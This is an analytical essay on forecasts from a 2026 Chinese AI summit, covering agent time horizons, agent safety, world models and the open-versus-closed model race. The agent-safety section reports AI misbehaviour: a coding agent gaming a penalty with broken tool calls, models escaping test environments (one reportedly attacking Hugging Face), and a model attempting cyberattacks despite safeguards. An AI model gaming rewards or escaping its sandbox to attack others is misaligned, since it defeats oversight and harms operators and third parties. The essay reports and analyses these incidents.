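The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This fits Li's figures, in which 3 to 5 hours of running replaced 8 to 16 hours of human work.

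But his starting point was high. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that in January the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Four days after the summit, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with about a one in five chance of more than 40, so she considered even the lower end of Li's range fairly unlikely. By March she thought she had been too cautious, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But METR had so few long tasks that the plausible range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

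METR then added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. METR counts working time, so 27 hours is a little over three eight-hour working days.

| | Hours of human work | Eight-hour days |
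|---|---|---|
| Li's figure for January | 8–16 | 1–2 |
| METR's best model in January | about 5 | about 0.6 |
| METR's best public model in November | up to 27 | up to 3.4 |
| Li's forecast for 2026 | 40–80 | 5–10 |

The horizon grew a little more than fivefold, as Li expected, although the two METR figures come from different sets of tasks. It was still more than a day and a half short of a five-day week. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months from the date of the report, it would reach 40 hours in late January 2027 and 80 hours in May. On this measure, Li's forecast was therefore early by a few months at most.

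*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a longer estimate, citing a report by The Information, a technology news site, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This agrees with METR's 27 hours if a week contains about five and a half hours of concentrated work a day. That is a reasonable way to count, since METR asked people to work as quickly as they could. But those people didn't know the projects beforehand, so 27 hours on METR's tasks could be equivalent to much less time for an employee who did.

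The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty hardly changed the doubling time. But if the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3, which would put the November figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The same correction would put the best model at 35 to 40 hours, but it might not apply to the new tasks, because most of their human times are estimates.

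Equal proportional increases in time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans two minutes were almost as difficult for AI as those that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. The growth from five to 27 hours therefore probably reflects more progress than a fivefold increase from four to 20 minutes did in earlier years.

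Li didn't say how often an agent had to succeed, and a 50 percent chance is low for a week's work. With β set to 1 for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon would finish a 40-hour task about 40 percent of the time and an 80-hour task about 25 percent of the time. It would succeed at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks shorter than seven hours.

### Vague goals and real jobs

METR's headline figure covers tasks with answers that can be checked, while Lin's delegated agent starts with a vague goal. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests closer to Lin's case. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports signs of progress in designing evaluations,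 where METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" when every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few of these tasks to estimate a trend.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in real jobs. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. He estimated the horizon at 80 percent reliability to be about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's results for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer.

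The gap is partly a result of choosing an 80 percent success rate. Suppose a quarter of employees' requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, for example because they leave out information the agent needs. No task would then be short enough for the agent to reach 80 percent, even if it did very well on long, clear assignments. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. Still, unclear requests are common at work, and an agent doing delegated work would have to cope with them.

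In Geopolitechs' version of the panel, Lin says that tasks confined to a screen "may be solved this year", but he expects work with robots and laboratory experiments to take longer. In ChinaTalk's version, he says only that some of this could happen quite quickly. If "solved" means done as well as a competent employee would do them, screen tasks haven't been solved. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including two of the strongest available to the public, on real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI, and none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

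### Chinese models on long tasks

These results come mostly from American models. METR has also tested Kimi K2 Thinking and several DeepSeek and Qwen models, but those are older. The most detailed comparison for a Chinese model from 2026 is in cybersecurity, where government evaluators tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. According to Forkast, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole exercise in one of ten attempts.

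If all the steps were equally hard and one failure ended an attempt, these averages would mean that K3 succeeded at each step about 95.8 percent of the time and the American models about 99.3 percent, so K3 would fail about six times as often per step. This is only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can often try again, but it shows how a difference of a few percentage points per step can separate an agent that usually finishes from one that rarely does.

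TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* also reports that K3 scored 32 percent on another test in the evaluation, compared with 24 percent for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The evaluators could run only some of their tests on K3, and they had switched off the American models' safeguards. The results are also a poor guide to other kinds of work. But they are consistent with Moonshot's own figure of 42 percent for K3 on long programming tasks, since both show that K3 can sometimes finish a long job but can't yet do so reliably.

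### Wrong words and wrong actions

In his answer on the next paradigm, Lin warned that a model prompted by its environment brings a bigger risk than "content safety", according to Geopolitechs. He worried more about what such a model might do than about what it might say, and gave the extreme example of throwing a bomb into a conference venue. According to Zhong, Yao similarly said that business customers were less afraid of slow AI than of AI that was "wrong and uncontrollable".

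A good argument for Lin's view is that a false answer usually does harm only after someone believes it or acts on it, which leaves a chance to catch the mistake. An agent's command takes effect immediately, and the agent may build on it for days before anyone looks. A wrong answer can still be very harmful, for instance when it concerns medicine or weapons, and an agent on a computer also acts by writing text. But a filter that looks for forbidden words can't do much about a command to delete a folder, because the same command is harmless for temporary files and disastrous for customer records.

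Companies can limit the damage by restricting what an agent can reach, keeping backups and requiring a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. But asking for approval conflicts with the purpose of delegating the job. A job of 1,000 actions will interrupt somebody ten times if one action in a hundred needs approval, and 100 times if one in ten does. People who get that many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

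Lin compared developing such a model to raising a child, who needs the right values as well as abilities. The comparison is useful because training can improve abilities without improving values. Cursor's coding agent, for example, learned to make broken tool calls because that helped it avoid a penalty. But a child becomes powerful slowly, with parents watching, while a developer can release a new model to millions of people in a day, and every copy will have the same flaws. Unlike a parent, a developer can also put the model through thousands of staged situations before release and give it new permissions one at a time.

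### Zhang Bo and Yang Zhilin on alignment and fear

In his closing remarks, Zhang Bo asked what would happen if AI stopped being a tool and became a "subject" that acts in its own right. He described three levels. AI had already reached the first, at which it can act usefully. At the second, it would bear responsibility for its actions, which he thought would be very hard to achieve. The third was consciousness, which he said people feared most but companies could consider later. Tang Jie, who was more open to the idea, said he somewhat supported research into self-awareness, by which he partly meant a model's ability to explain its own behavior, and that AI might one day be conscious.

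Zhang also questioned alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. In ChinaTalk, he says that people are greedy and deceptive, that machines originally had neither trait, and that humans are clearly not the highest standard. He is right that imitating people would be a bad goal. But most alignment researchers want AI to follow principles that people have chosen, and people can choose better principles than they live by. Who should choose them is a harder problem, which he didn't address. His claim about machines also fits language models poorly, because they learn from human writing, which is full of greed and deception, and absorb some of both before anyone tries to align them.

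Zhang thought it more important to govern people, meaning researchers and users, than machines. This makes sense as a rule about responsibility for delegated agents: if a machine can't be held responsible, somebody has to answer for giving it access to a bank account or leaving it unsupervised for three days. But rules for people can't prevent every unintended mistake. An agent can do something dangerous even when a careful user gives it a reasonable instruction, and only better training or technical limits will help with that. Zhang's approach therefore works better as an addition to Lin's concern with values than as a replacement.

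Yang Zhilin addressed the risks by quoting a conversation with Kimi, his company Moonshot's model. According to ChinaTalk's summary, Kimi's answer was that abandoning AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilization, and that fear must not bring progress to a halt. The answer isn't independent support for his view, since Moonshot trained Kimi and Yang chose which conversation to quote. It works as an argument against giving up AGI forever. But delaying one release wouldn't lower that limit, so the argument offers little help with the decisions a company actually faces, such as whether to spend another two months testing an agent or whether to let it send money without approval.

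### Agent safety after the summit

The material the four companies published in 2026 deals more with reliability than with loss of control. Examples include Zhipu's use of an agent to find loopholes in training tasks, Moonshot's warning about K3's unexpected decisions and the safety rules in some of Tencent's CL-bench tasks. At the summit, Lin said Alibaba supplied its cloud customers with "guardrails", tools that usually screen a model's inputs and outputs.

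Outside assessments of Moonshot's agents found weak safeguards. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists no safety framework for the 2025 Kimi agent in its entry *Kimi OK Computer*. The government evaluators who tested K3 found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards, and Moonshot can't see how they use it. In August, DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* reported that a security firm had found that K3 escaped from a test environment developed by a British government institute.

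American agents caused trouble too. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, describes how an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An American model refused to help with the defense, so the defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The incident supports Lin's view that actions are the larger danger. It also shows a drawback of strict safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss attacks may be useless to someone under attack.

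Graylin found that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as regulatory compliance, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. The regulations mostly concern content, which Lin considered the smaller risk. Several people told Graylin that American limits on chip sales made safety worse by leaving companies with less computing power for testing. That may be true, but they had an obvious interest in getting more chips.

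His co-author Triolo was more encouraged by a growing network of Chinese institutions that test AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has begun to evaluate how agents behave and use tools. But he saw little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent or Zhipu.

The government also began to pay more attention. Arcesati, in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments published by Stanford's DigiChina project, notes that Xi Jinping warned of "loss of control" in his speech at the Shanghai conference, his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. China's internet regulator published an initiative on the global governance of AI agents around the same time. Speakers at the conference discussed whether agents should have legal status and liability, which is close to Zhang's question about responsibility. Arcesati thought it was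 still unclear whether China's leaders shared the international worry about misaligned AI, and whether the speech would lead to more technical safety research or just tighter regulation of the industry.

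## World models and multimodal models as a route to AGI

Nobody at AGI-Next argued that world models would lead to AGI, and they were not among the summit's main forecasts. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. The phrase occurs once in Wallstreetcn's transcript and never in ChinaTalk's shorter one. Lin Junyang used it while talking about photo editing. Users had complained that when Qwen's model removed a person from a picture, the rest shifted slightly, and his team concentrated on fixing this in the next version. He added that, with everyone talking about world models, it still mattered a great deal whether developers could build something that obeys physical laws.

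The speakers said much more about multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text, than about world models. The two overlap, but a multimodal model may describe a photograph of a falling cup well without being able to predict where the cup will land.

### Tang Jie and "sensory integration"

Tang compared multimodal models to human "sensory integration", the way people combine sight, sound and touch into one perception. He wanted "native" multimodal models, which usually means models trained on several kinds of input together, rather than text models with vision added later. He admitted that multimodal models, including Zhipu's, had attracted little attention in 2025 because most developers were working on text. He still made sensory integration one of his three priorities for 2026.

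He thought only a model with this ability could carry out long tasks on phones and computers. Once it could, AI would have an "occupation", meaning it could do a whole job rather than separate pieces of one. He said AI could enter the physical world only after that.

The last step is hard to dispute, since a robot needs senses. The first is weaker because, although sight lets an agent attempt more long tasks, many long tasks don't require it. Zhipu's phone agent, AutoGLM, presses buttons designed for people, but Tang said earlier in the same talk that ideally it would call an API, a direct connection between programs, and never look at the screen. It needs to see because many apps don't offer an API. A coding agent can also work for hours on files and error messages, which are all text.

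### Lin Junyang's models with eyes

Lin wanted models with "eyes" for the same practical reason, since a coding agent that operates a computer has to see the screen. He also believed that anything intelligent should naturally be multimodal. He recalled a system his team had sketched in 2022, with a "brain" in the middle that would take in and produce every kind of data, and called this the true vision of AGI. He acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether multimodality makes a model more intelligent.

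Lin's own results gave little sign that adding vision improves a model's reasoning in general. He said it had often made models "dumber", and he was pleased that Qwen's latest vision model had roughly matched the team's 235-billion-parameter language model. If vision did help, the vision model should have done better than the text-only one. Qwen's Omni model, which also handles sound, still lost a little ability. These results don't settle the question, because native multimodal models, which Lin distinguished from Qwen's vision model, might benefit more.

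He also said that models could pick out finer details than he could with his nearsightedness and astigmatism, yet they confused left and right. His team had spent a long time on a test of which way a living subject was facing. One likely cause is that captions seldom mention direction, so a model can match most pictures to their descriptions without learning it. Captions that do mention direction are ambiguous, because the right hand of a person facing the camera is on the left of the picture. This is a minor fault in a chatbot, but it could make a robot pick up the wrong bottle.

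Lin thought first-person video might help models understand space. Most online video shows people from the outside, while smart glasses would record what the wearer sees. He wanted to combine such data in a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in images and instructions and produces movements for a robot. The amount of data would be a problem. If glasses recorded one image a second at 250 tokens per image, an hour would fill 900,000 tokens, nearly all of a million-token context, and a sixteen-hour day would need 14.4 million.

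Lin was also interested in models that produce images as part of their thinking. In geometry, a student often has to draw an extra line to see the solution, and Lin thought a model might need to generate the drawing too. He said he had pictures in his own mind and found this kind of imagination useful. Drawing while reasoning is closer to a world model than the photo editing he mentioned, though a geometry drawing doesn't have to predict what happens next.

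Lin pointed out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had not directly transformed drug development, because researchers still need physical experiments. He asked whether AI could one day direct robots to run those experiments, and said this was the kind of long job he imagined for agents. He expected such work to become "even more interesting" over the next three to five years, but he didn't promise robot-run laboratories by a particular date.

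### How a world model works

*A talk on world models* reduces the idea to one line:

(z_t, a_t) → ẑ_{t+1}

Here z_t is the model's description of the present situation, a_t is a possible action, and ẑ_{t+1} is the situation predicted to follow. To plan, software tries different actions inside the model, scores the predicted results and carries out the one that scores best.

Suppose a mug stands 30 centimeters from the edge of a table, and a robot has to slide it to within 10 centimeters of the edge so someone can reach it.

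| Push the robot considers | Predicted result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 20 cm from the edge | too far away |
| 25 cm | 5 cm from the edge | within reach |
| 35 cm | on the floor | reject |

The robot chooses the second push without having to try the third and break a mug. After the push, it looks at the table again, because the mug may have slid further than predicted, and plans its next move from there. Longer plans are harder to search. Three possible pushes at each of ten steps make 59,049 sequences, so the software usually samples some rather than trying them all.

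This differs from ordinary prediction because it includes the action. A model that learns from actions and their results can distinguish causes from coincidences more easily than one that only watches. For example, someone who watches many videos of streets will notice that umbrellas and rain go together, and might guess that opening an umbrella brings rain. Opening one indoors would show them that it doesn't.

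Most video has no record of the actions behind it, such as the force a hand applied, so some developers train a model to compare successive frames and infer a compact code for what happened between them. They can then use a smaller amount of robot data to connect those codes to actual movements.

Developers also have to decide what the model should predict. The mug shows how different the choices are:

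| The model predicts | In the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| the next token | after "the mug slid off the table and", the word "fell" | the words leave out most of the scene |
| the next video frame | every pixel of the picture a moment later | most pixels don't matter |
| an abstract next state | a few numbers that stand for the mug's position and speed | the numbers may leave out something important |

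A frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with three color values per pixel, contains about 2.8 million numbers. If the mug is 60 pixels wide and 80 high, it covers about half a percent of the frame, so a model could predict 99 percent of the pixels correctly and still get the mug completely wrong. AWS's *World models and the multimodal AI stack rewriting the rules of robotics* names Nvidia's Cosmos and Runway's GWM-1 as models that predict frames after a given action, and mentions the same drawback, that they spend a lot of computing on irrelevant pixels. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 predicts such frames at 24 per second, fast enough for a person to move around in the generated scene.

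The alternative is to predict a simplified internal state, as Danijar Hafner and Timothy Lillicrap did at DeepMind with their Dreamer models. This takes much less computation, but training can go wrong in a way that frame prediction can't. If the model learns to describe every scene with the same numbers, it can predict the next description perfectly even though the description contains no information about the scene. Developers need extra training rules to prevent this. The description also has to include what matters for the task. For a robot carrying the mug, that includes whether the mug is full, which may be hard to see and easy to leave out.

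### Next-state prediction

The strongest claims for world models in Beijing that week came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. On 8 January, two days before the summit, it published its ten technology trends for 2026. The first, reproduced in Huanqiu's *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势* (2026), was that world models had become the "consensus direction" for AGI and that next-state prediction might become the new paradigm. Zhang's *China's BAAI Sees AI Shifting From Language Models to Physical World Understanding* (2026) reports that BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, described a move "from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world".

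The summit offers little evidence of a "consensus". Tang named multimodality as only one of several possible sources of a new paradigm, and the other three speakers emphasized other methods. BAAI also had a reason to favor multimodality, since it presented its own multimodal model, WuJie, as evidence that the approach worked.

By June, the academy was more cautious. It made world models the main theme of its annual conference, where, 每日经济新闻 reports, it sorted existing work into four groups:

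- models built around language, including vision-language and VLA models;
- video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and ByteDance's Seedance;
- models of three-dimensional space, such as Marble from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs;
- models that predict abstract visual features, such as Yann LeCun's JEPA series.

Wang thought all four were still far from a general model of the physical world. JEPA comes closest to next-state prediction, but he thought that predicting how visual features change was not the same as learning physical laws. He also complained that people were misusing the term "world model" and hoped the field would gradually agree on what it meant, though he had called world models a consensus five months earlier. Qwen and Zhipu were already building world models in January if vision-language models count, but Wang's account suggests that nobody had one if the term covers only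 models that reliably predict physical results.

BAAI presented a new model at the conference, Physis-v0.1. CGTN (2026) reports that the academy described it as the world's first general world foundation model. Wang's description was more modest and fits the version number better. He told 每日经济新闻 that the model was "very preliminary" and still in training, and that BAAI had not made a major world-model release.

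### Why text might not be enough

Zhang Bo's closing speech contained the best argument at the summit for going beyond text, although he didn't mention world models. He said language models rest on the linguist J. R. Firth's idea that the words around a word determine its meaning. Turning patterns in which words appear together into numbers let computers calculate with language. But Zhang thought this only approximated meaning, however much data developers added. He said the resulting faults included weak links between words and the things they refer to, a poor grasp of causes, and no closed loop between acting and observing the result.

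The first of the five requirements in his own definition of AGI was multimodal understanding that stays consistent in space and time. He explained that different kinds of data are hard to line up. Video arrives frame by frame, for example, while the sentence "she dropped the glass" might describe half a second of a one-minute clip. A model that matches the sentence to the wrong half-second may learn that glasses break before they fall.

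A practical argument for world models is that robots learn slowly and damage things. If one attempt takes a minute, a robot running nonstop can make 1,440 attempts a day, while a world model can simulate thousands at once. It can also generate situations that are too rare or dangerous to film. An Bo, the Nanyang Technological University researcher who also spoke at the June conference, told Global Times that in February Waymo had adapted Genie 3 to generate scenes for its driverless cars, including a tornado, an elephant on the road and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. He called world models a core piece of the puzzle for AGI because an intelligence that doesn't understand the physical world is hardly complete.

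An Bo's argument depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI must be able to do household chores, it needs some way to predict physical events. If it means doing most intellectual work, text may be enough for a large part of that work. Programming is the clearest example, because agents work in a text environment and can see exactly what each command did. The loop between acting and observing that Zhang says is missing already exists there. He may be right that a language model only approximates meaning, but for people who need software, the approximation is good enough if the software works.

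A middle position is that world models are necessary for skilled movement but not for most reasoning. A language model can learn a good deal about the physical world from text, including that mugs break when they fall. It is much less likely to learn how hard to push a particular mug on a particular table, because nobody writes that down.

### Getting physics wrong

Video generators can produce convincing pictures of impossible events, so they may not be the quickest way to a world model, even though they learn from enormous amounts of film.

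Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), mostly at ByteDance and Tsinghua, tested this with simple simulated videos in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. A program generated the videos from known laws of motion, so the researchers could measure exactly how far off a model's predictions were. In one experiment, they trained a model on balls moving at low and high speeds but none in between, then gave it the first frames of a ball moving at a middle speed. The ball should have kept that speed, but in the model's videos it tended to drift towards one of the speeds from training. The model had learned to imitate the nearest example instead of learning the general rule that a ball keeps moving at the same speed unless something acts on it.

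In another experiment, where several objects interacted, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67 to 10 percent when the researchers increased the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60. The improvement was in handling new combinations of familiar objects and movements. Speeds and sizes outside the training range remained difficult, even with larger models and more data. The models were small and trained only on simple shapes, so the experiments are better evidence of how a video model can fail than of how often commercial models do.

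In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models on real events. They filmed 66 scenes, such as objects falling, colliding or sinking into liquid, twice from each of three angles, which produced 396 eight-second videos. The models received the beginning of a video, sometimes only a single frame, and had to generate the next five seconds. Software then compared where, when and how much things moved in the generated and real videos.

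The same domino run never falls in exactly the same way twice, so the researchers used the second take to set the scale, with 100 percent being the level of agreement between two real takes. The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 percent when it was given several seconds of the original video. OpenAI's Sora scored 10 percent, although its videos looked the most realistic. When the researchers used a multimodal model to pick out the generated video from a pair, it identified Sora's only 55.6 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

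So realism and physical accuracy are separate abilities, at least in those models. The scoring is strict, because a model loses points for showing a possible event other than the one that occurred, or for moving the camera when it should stay still. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how well the best video generators performed by late 2026. But training a model to make attractive videos doesn't directly reward it for getting the physics right.

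Long predictions make this worse. An Bo told Global Times that short generated scenes look very realistic, but that errors accumulate as the model continues, until the picture blurs, objects vanish or events break physical laws. Suppose a model places a ball one millimeter from its true position and the error grows by 5 percent with every frame. At 24 frames per second, the ball is about 3 millimeters off after one second and 13 centimeters off after 100 frames, or just over four seconds. A robot can limit the error by looking at the real scene every second and restarting its prediction, which works for sliding a mug but not for a decision whose consequences appear only after a minute.

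### Games, cars and robots in 2026

Investors were backing world models before these problems were solved. The Information reported early in 2026 that PixVerse, a Chinese start-up backed by Alibaba, was close to raising $200 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. PixVerse had just introduced R1, a "real-time world model" that competes with Google's Project Genie. By August, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Turn to World Models to Reimagine Video Games* (2026), Chinese start-ups were using large funding rounds to bring world models into games.

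Games are a sensible place to begin, because a door that disappears when the player turns around is annoying but harmless. However, success in games is weak evidence for a route to AGI. Players want a world that responds quickly and looks good, and they may even prefer unrealistic physics, so PixVerse could make a lot of money from games without its models becoming useful for robots.

Simulated scenes for driverless cars need better physics, but engineers can check the scenes before using them for training and keep testing the cars on real roads. A robot that plans with a world model has less protection from bad predictions because it acts on them immediately.

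Robotics remained the hardest application. In June, China Securities Journal (2026) reported that Chinese robots' bodies had improved greatly and some were working in factories and warehouses. But Wang Zhongyuan said they still struggled to adapt to new places and perform many tasks. He expected widespread use in homes to take a long time because of safety, battery life and the complexity of household work. BAAI responded with RoboBrain Orca, a model that controls robots by predicting physical states.

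Wang He, chief technology officer of the robotics company Galbot, gave the conference a more specific forecast. He expected first-person video of people at work to bring robots to a "GPT-3.5 level" of pretraining within two years. He distinguished "world action models", which are built around movement, from world models in general. Galbot had used a billion frames of simulated data, equal to about 16 months of continuous video at 24 frames per second, to train a robot to grasp objects it had not practised on. That data covered only grasping, and for other tasks the company still relied on people controlling robots remotely. Wang He thought first-person video could supply the missing data, because a model could learn patterns of movement from it without labels. His reasoning is similar to Lin's idea about smart glasses, and it makes Lin's three to five years look reasonable for robots that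 do simple laboratory work. However, GPT-3.5 was useful but made frequent mistakes, and a robot handling chemicals has to be more reliable.

The four speakers' companies also worked in these areas. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 could process text, images and video together, according to eWeek's *China’s ‘AI Tigers’ Pounce*. In October 2025, Lin had announced a small robotics team at Qwen. In July 2025, Tencent had released HunyuanWorld, which generates three-dimensional scenes users can explore, but Yao didn't mention it at the summit. The models that Zhipu and Moonshot documented most fully in 2026, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, still learn mainly by predicting the next token.

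That may have been the right commercial priority. Wang Zhongyuan, who had more reason than most to promote world models, told 每日经济新闻 that over the next two to three years AI programming would probably affect industries more directly and quickly than world models.

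## Open models, closed models and the distance to the American labs

Tang Jie warned the summit that China's recent successes with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, might make people think it had overtaken America. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says "our gap might still be widening" because the American models are mostly closed. He thought Chinese developers were playing at open source "to make ourselves feel good", though he also said they were doing well in some areas. The introduction to Geopolitechs' version attributes a weaker claim to him, that the gap "may not have narrowed", but Liu also quotes him as saying that it may be widening.

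His point about open models is sound. A ranking of open-weight models leaves out Claude and Gemini, so a Chinese model can come first in it without getting closer to them. Download counts also leave out closed models. Fortune (2026) reported about 3 billion downloads for Qwen in August, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's in 2026, but nobody can download Claude. Usage figures are more informative. Liu cites a study by OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in which the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent at its highest in 2025. Closed models still had about 70 percent. Liu calls these figures "downloads", but they must measure use.

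However, closed weights alone don't hide how good a model is. Anyone who pays for access to Claude can give it the same test as Kimi or GLM, and many organizations do. If the gap is wider than it looks, the comparison must be missing something besides the weights.

### How a gap can stay hidden

American companies may have better models that they haven't released. Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, while a Chinese company releases its own as soon as it is ready. If the Chinese model matches one the American company began selling six months ago, the real distance is nine months. Outsiders can't measure this delay, and Chinese companies also have unreleased models, which would shorten the distance. But a company that needs attention and customers quickly has less reason to delay a release.

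Test scores can also make a model look more useful than it is. Yao Shunyu told the panel that China gave a lot of weight to leaderboards. He praised DeepSeek for asking what was right to do and what felt good in real use, and said that Claude might not top the programming rankings even though everyone knew it was among the most usable models. A developer can raise a score without cheating, by training on tasks that resemble the test or by letting the model write far more tokens than a customer would pay for. Zhipu had a mild version of this problem when GLM-4.5 did well on coding tests but then produced a buggy game.

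American developers can do the same, so inflated scores distort the comparison only if Chinese developers inflate theirs more. Yao evidently thought they did. Zvi Mowshowitz offers some support for this in *On Kimi K3*, where he judges that Moonshot's model probably does better on benchmarks than in practice and points out that all its published scores come from the maximum effort setting.

### Why Alibaba published Qwen's weights

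Lin Junyang gave a less strategic account of open models than Tang did, and said chance played a large part in his team's decision to publish. In 2023, the team tested ideas on an internal model with 1.8 billion parameters before spending more on larger models. A junior colleague suggested publishing it. Lin didn't see the point because the model was almost unusable, but the colleague explained that many students couldn't afford to run experiments on a model with 7 billion parameters, and that a smaller one might help them graduate on time.

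Phone makers then told the team that 7 billion parameters were too many and 1.8 billion too few, and asked for a model with 3 to 4 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the 7-billion model takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory, the 1.8-billion model about 3.6, and the size they asked for about 6 to 8, so the request makes sense for a phone that also has to run other software.

People outside the Qwen team told it about problems it would not have found by itself. Lin asked some Korean friends why they hadn't used Qwen when they built their own model, Solar, and they told him it didn't understand any Korean. He was hurt, looked into it and found the problem easy to fix. Users in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu. Qwen 3 eventually supported 119 languages and dialects, but no African languages yet, because data for them was hard to collect. The complaint about photo edits that shifted the rest of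 the picture also came from outside, and Lin said his team would never have thought of it.

Companies with closed models get complaints from customers too, but the Korean developers were deciding whether to build on Qwen's weights, and people who want to do that will find different faults from people who chat with the model. Published weights also protect users. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Liu that if America imposed sanctions on a Chinese developer, other people could still use products based on its open models.

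### What Lin's 20 percent refers to

At the end of the panel, Li Guangmi asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this a dangerous question and talked about the obstacles until Li pressed him for a number. He then said 20 percent, and added that this was already very optimistic. Liu and OODA Loop's *China AI has 'less than 20%' chance to exceed US* both report his figure as below 20 percent, probably because calling 20 percent optimistic suggests that he may privately expect less.

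Other summaries change what the number refers to. Business Today (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes it as the chance of a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs", and the introduction to the Wallstreetcn transcript describes it as the chance of leading the next paradigm. Li's question didn't mention breakthroughs. He had asked about a new paradigm much earlier, in a question to Yao, who said OpenAI was the most likely company to lead one in 2027.

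Either outcome can easily happen without the other. Google's researchers invented the Transformer, but OpenAI built the most famous product on it. A Chinese company could likewise discover the next paradigm and lose the lead to a competitor with more computing power, or take the lead by using existing methods better. Lin's figure covers every way a Chinese company could take first place.

It also covers every Chinese company. That matters because China's strength, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), is a changing group of dozens of capable developers rather than a few champions. If ten companies each had an independent 2 percent chance of taking the lead, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 18 percent. Their chances aren't independent, though, because they all need chips from the same limited supply. A shortage that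 holds back one will probably hold back the rest.

Yao thought the probability was "actually quite high". He argued that China copies a discovery very quickly once someone else has made it, and often does better in particular areas, as it had with manufacturing and electric cars. He attached conditions, including better access to chips, a stronger market for business software and more people willing to take big risks. Yang Qiang was hopeful for similar reasons. He recalled that the internet started in America but that Chinese applications such as WeChat became world leaders.

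Tang gave no number. He acknowledged a research gap between the two countries, especially between their corporate laboratories, and named three things that could help China close it. The first was that China had young people willing to do very risky work. The second was that the environment for them was improving, and the government could improve it further so that people like Lin spent less time on delivery work and more on new ideas. The third was researchers' willingness to keep going when conditions were poor, since he thought conditions would never be perfect.

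Yao and Lin agreed on most of the facts but differed mainly on how far fast copying can take a company. A developer that reproduces each discovery within a few months can stay close to the leader indefinitely, but it moves ahead only if the leader slows down or if it makes a discovery first. In electric cars, the older companies slowed down because they had a petrol car business to protect. The leading American AI companies have no comparable older business.

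### Computing power

Lin's main reason for caution was that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's. He also said that OpenAI and others devoted a huge amount of their computing power to next-generation research, while Chinese companies needed most of theirs to serve customers. These two disadvantages multiply. If an American company has ten times as many processors as a Chinese one and uses half of them for research, while the Chinese company can use only a fifth, the American company has 25 times as much computing power for research.

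Epoch AI's estimates of how much computation went into individual models fit Lin's range. The table also gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Developer | Operations used in training | Index score | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | closed |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | closed |
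| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145.3 | closed |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 | open weights |

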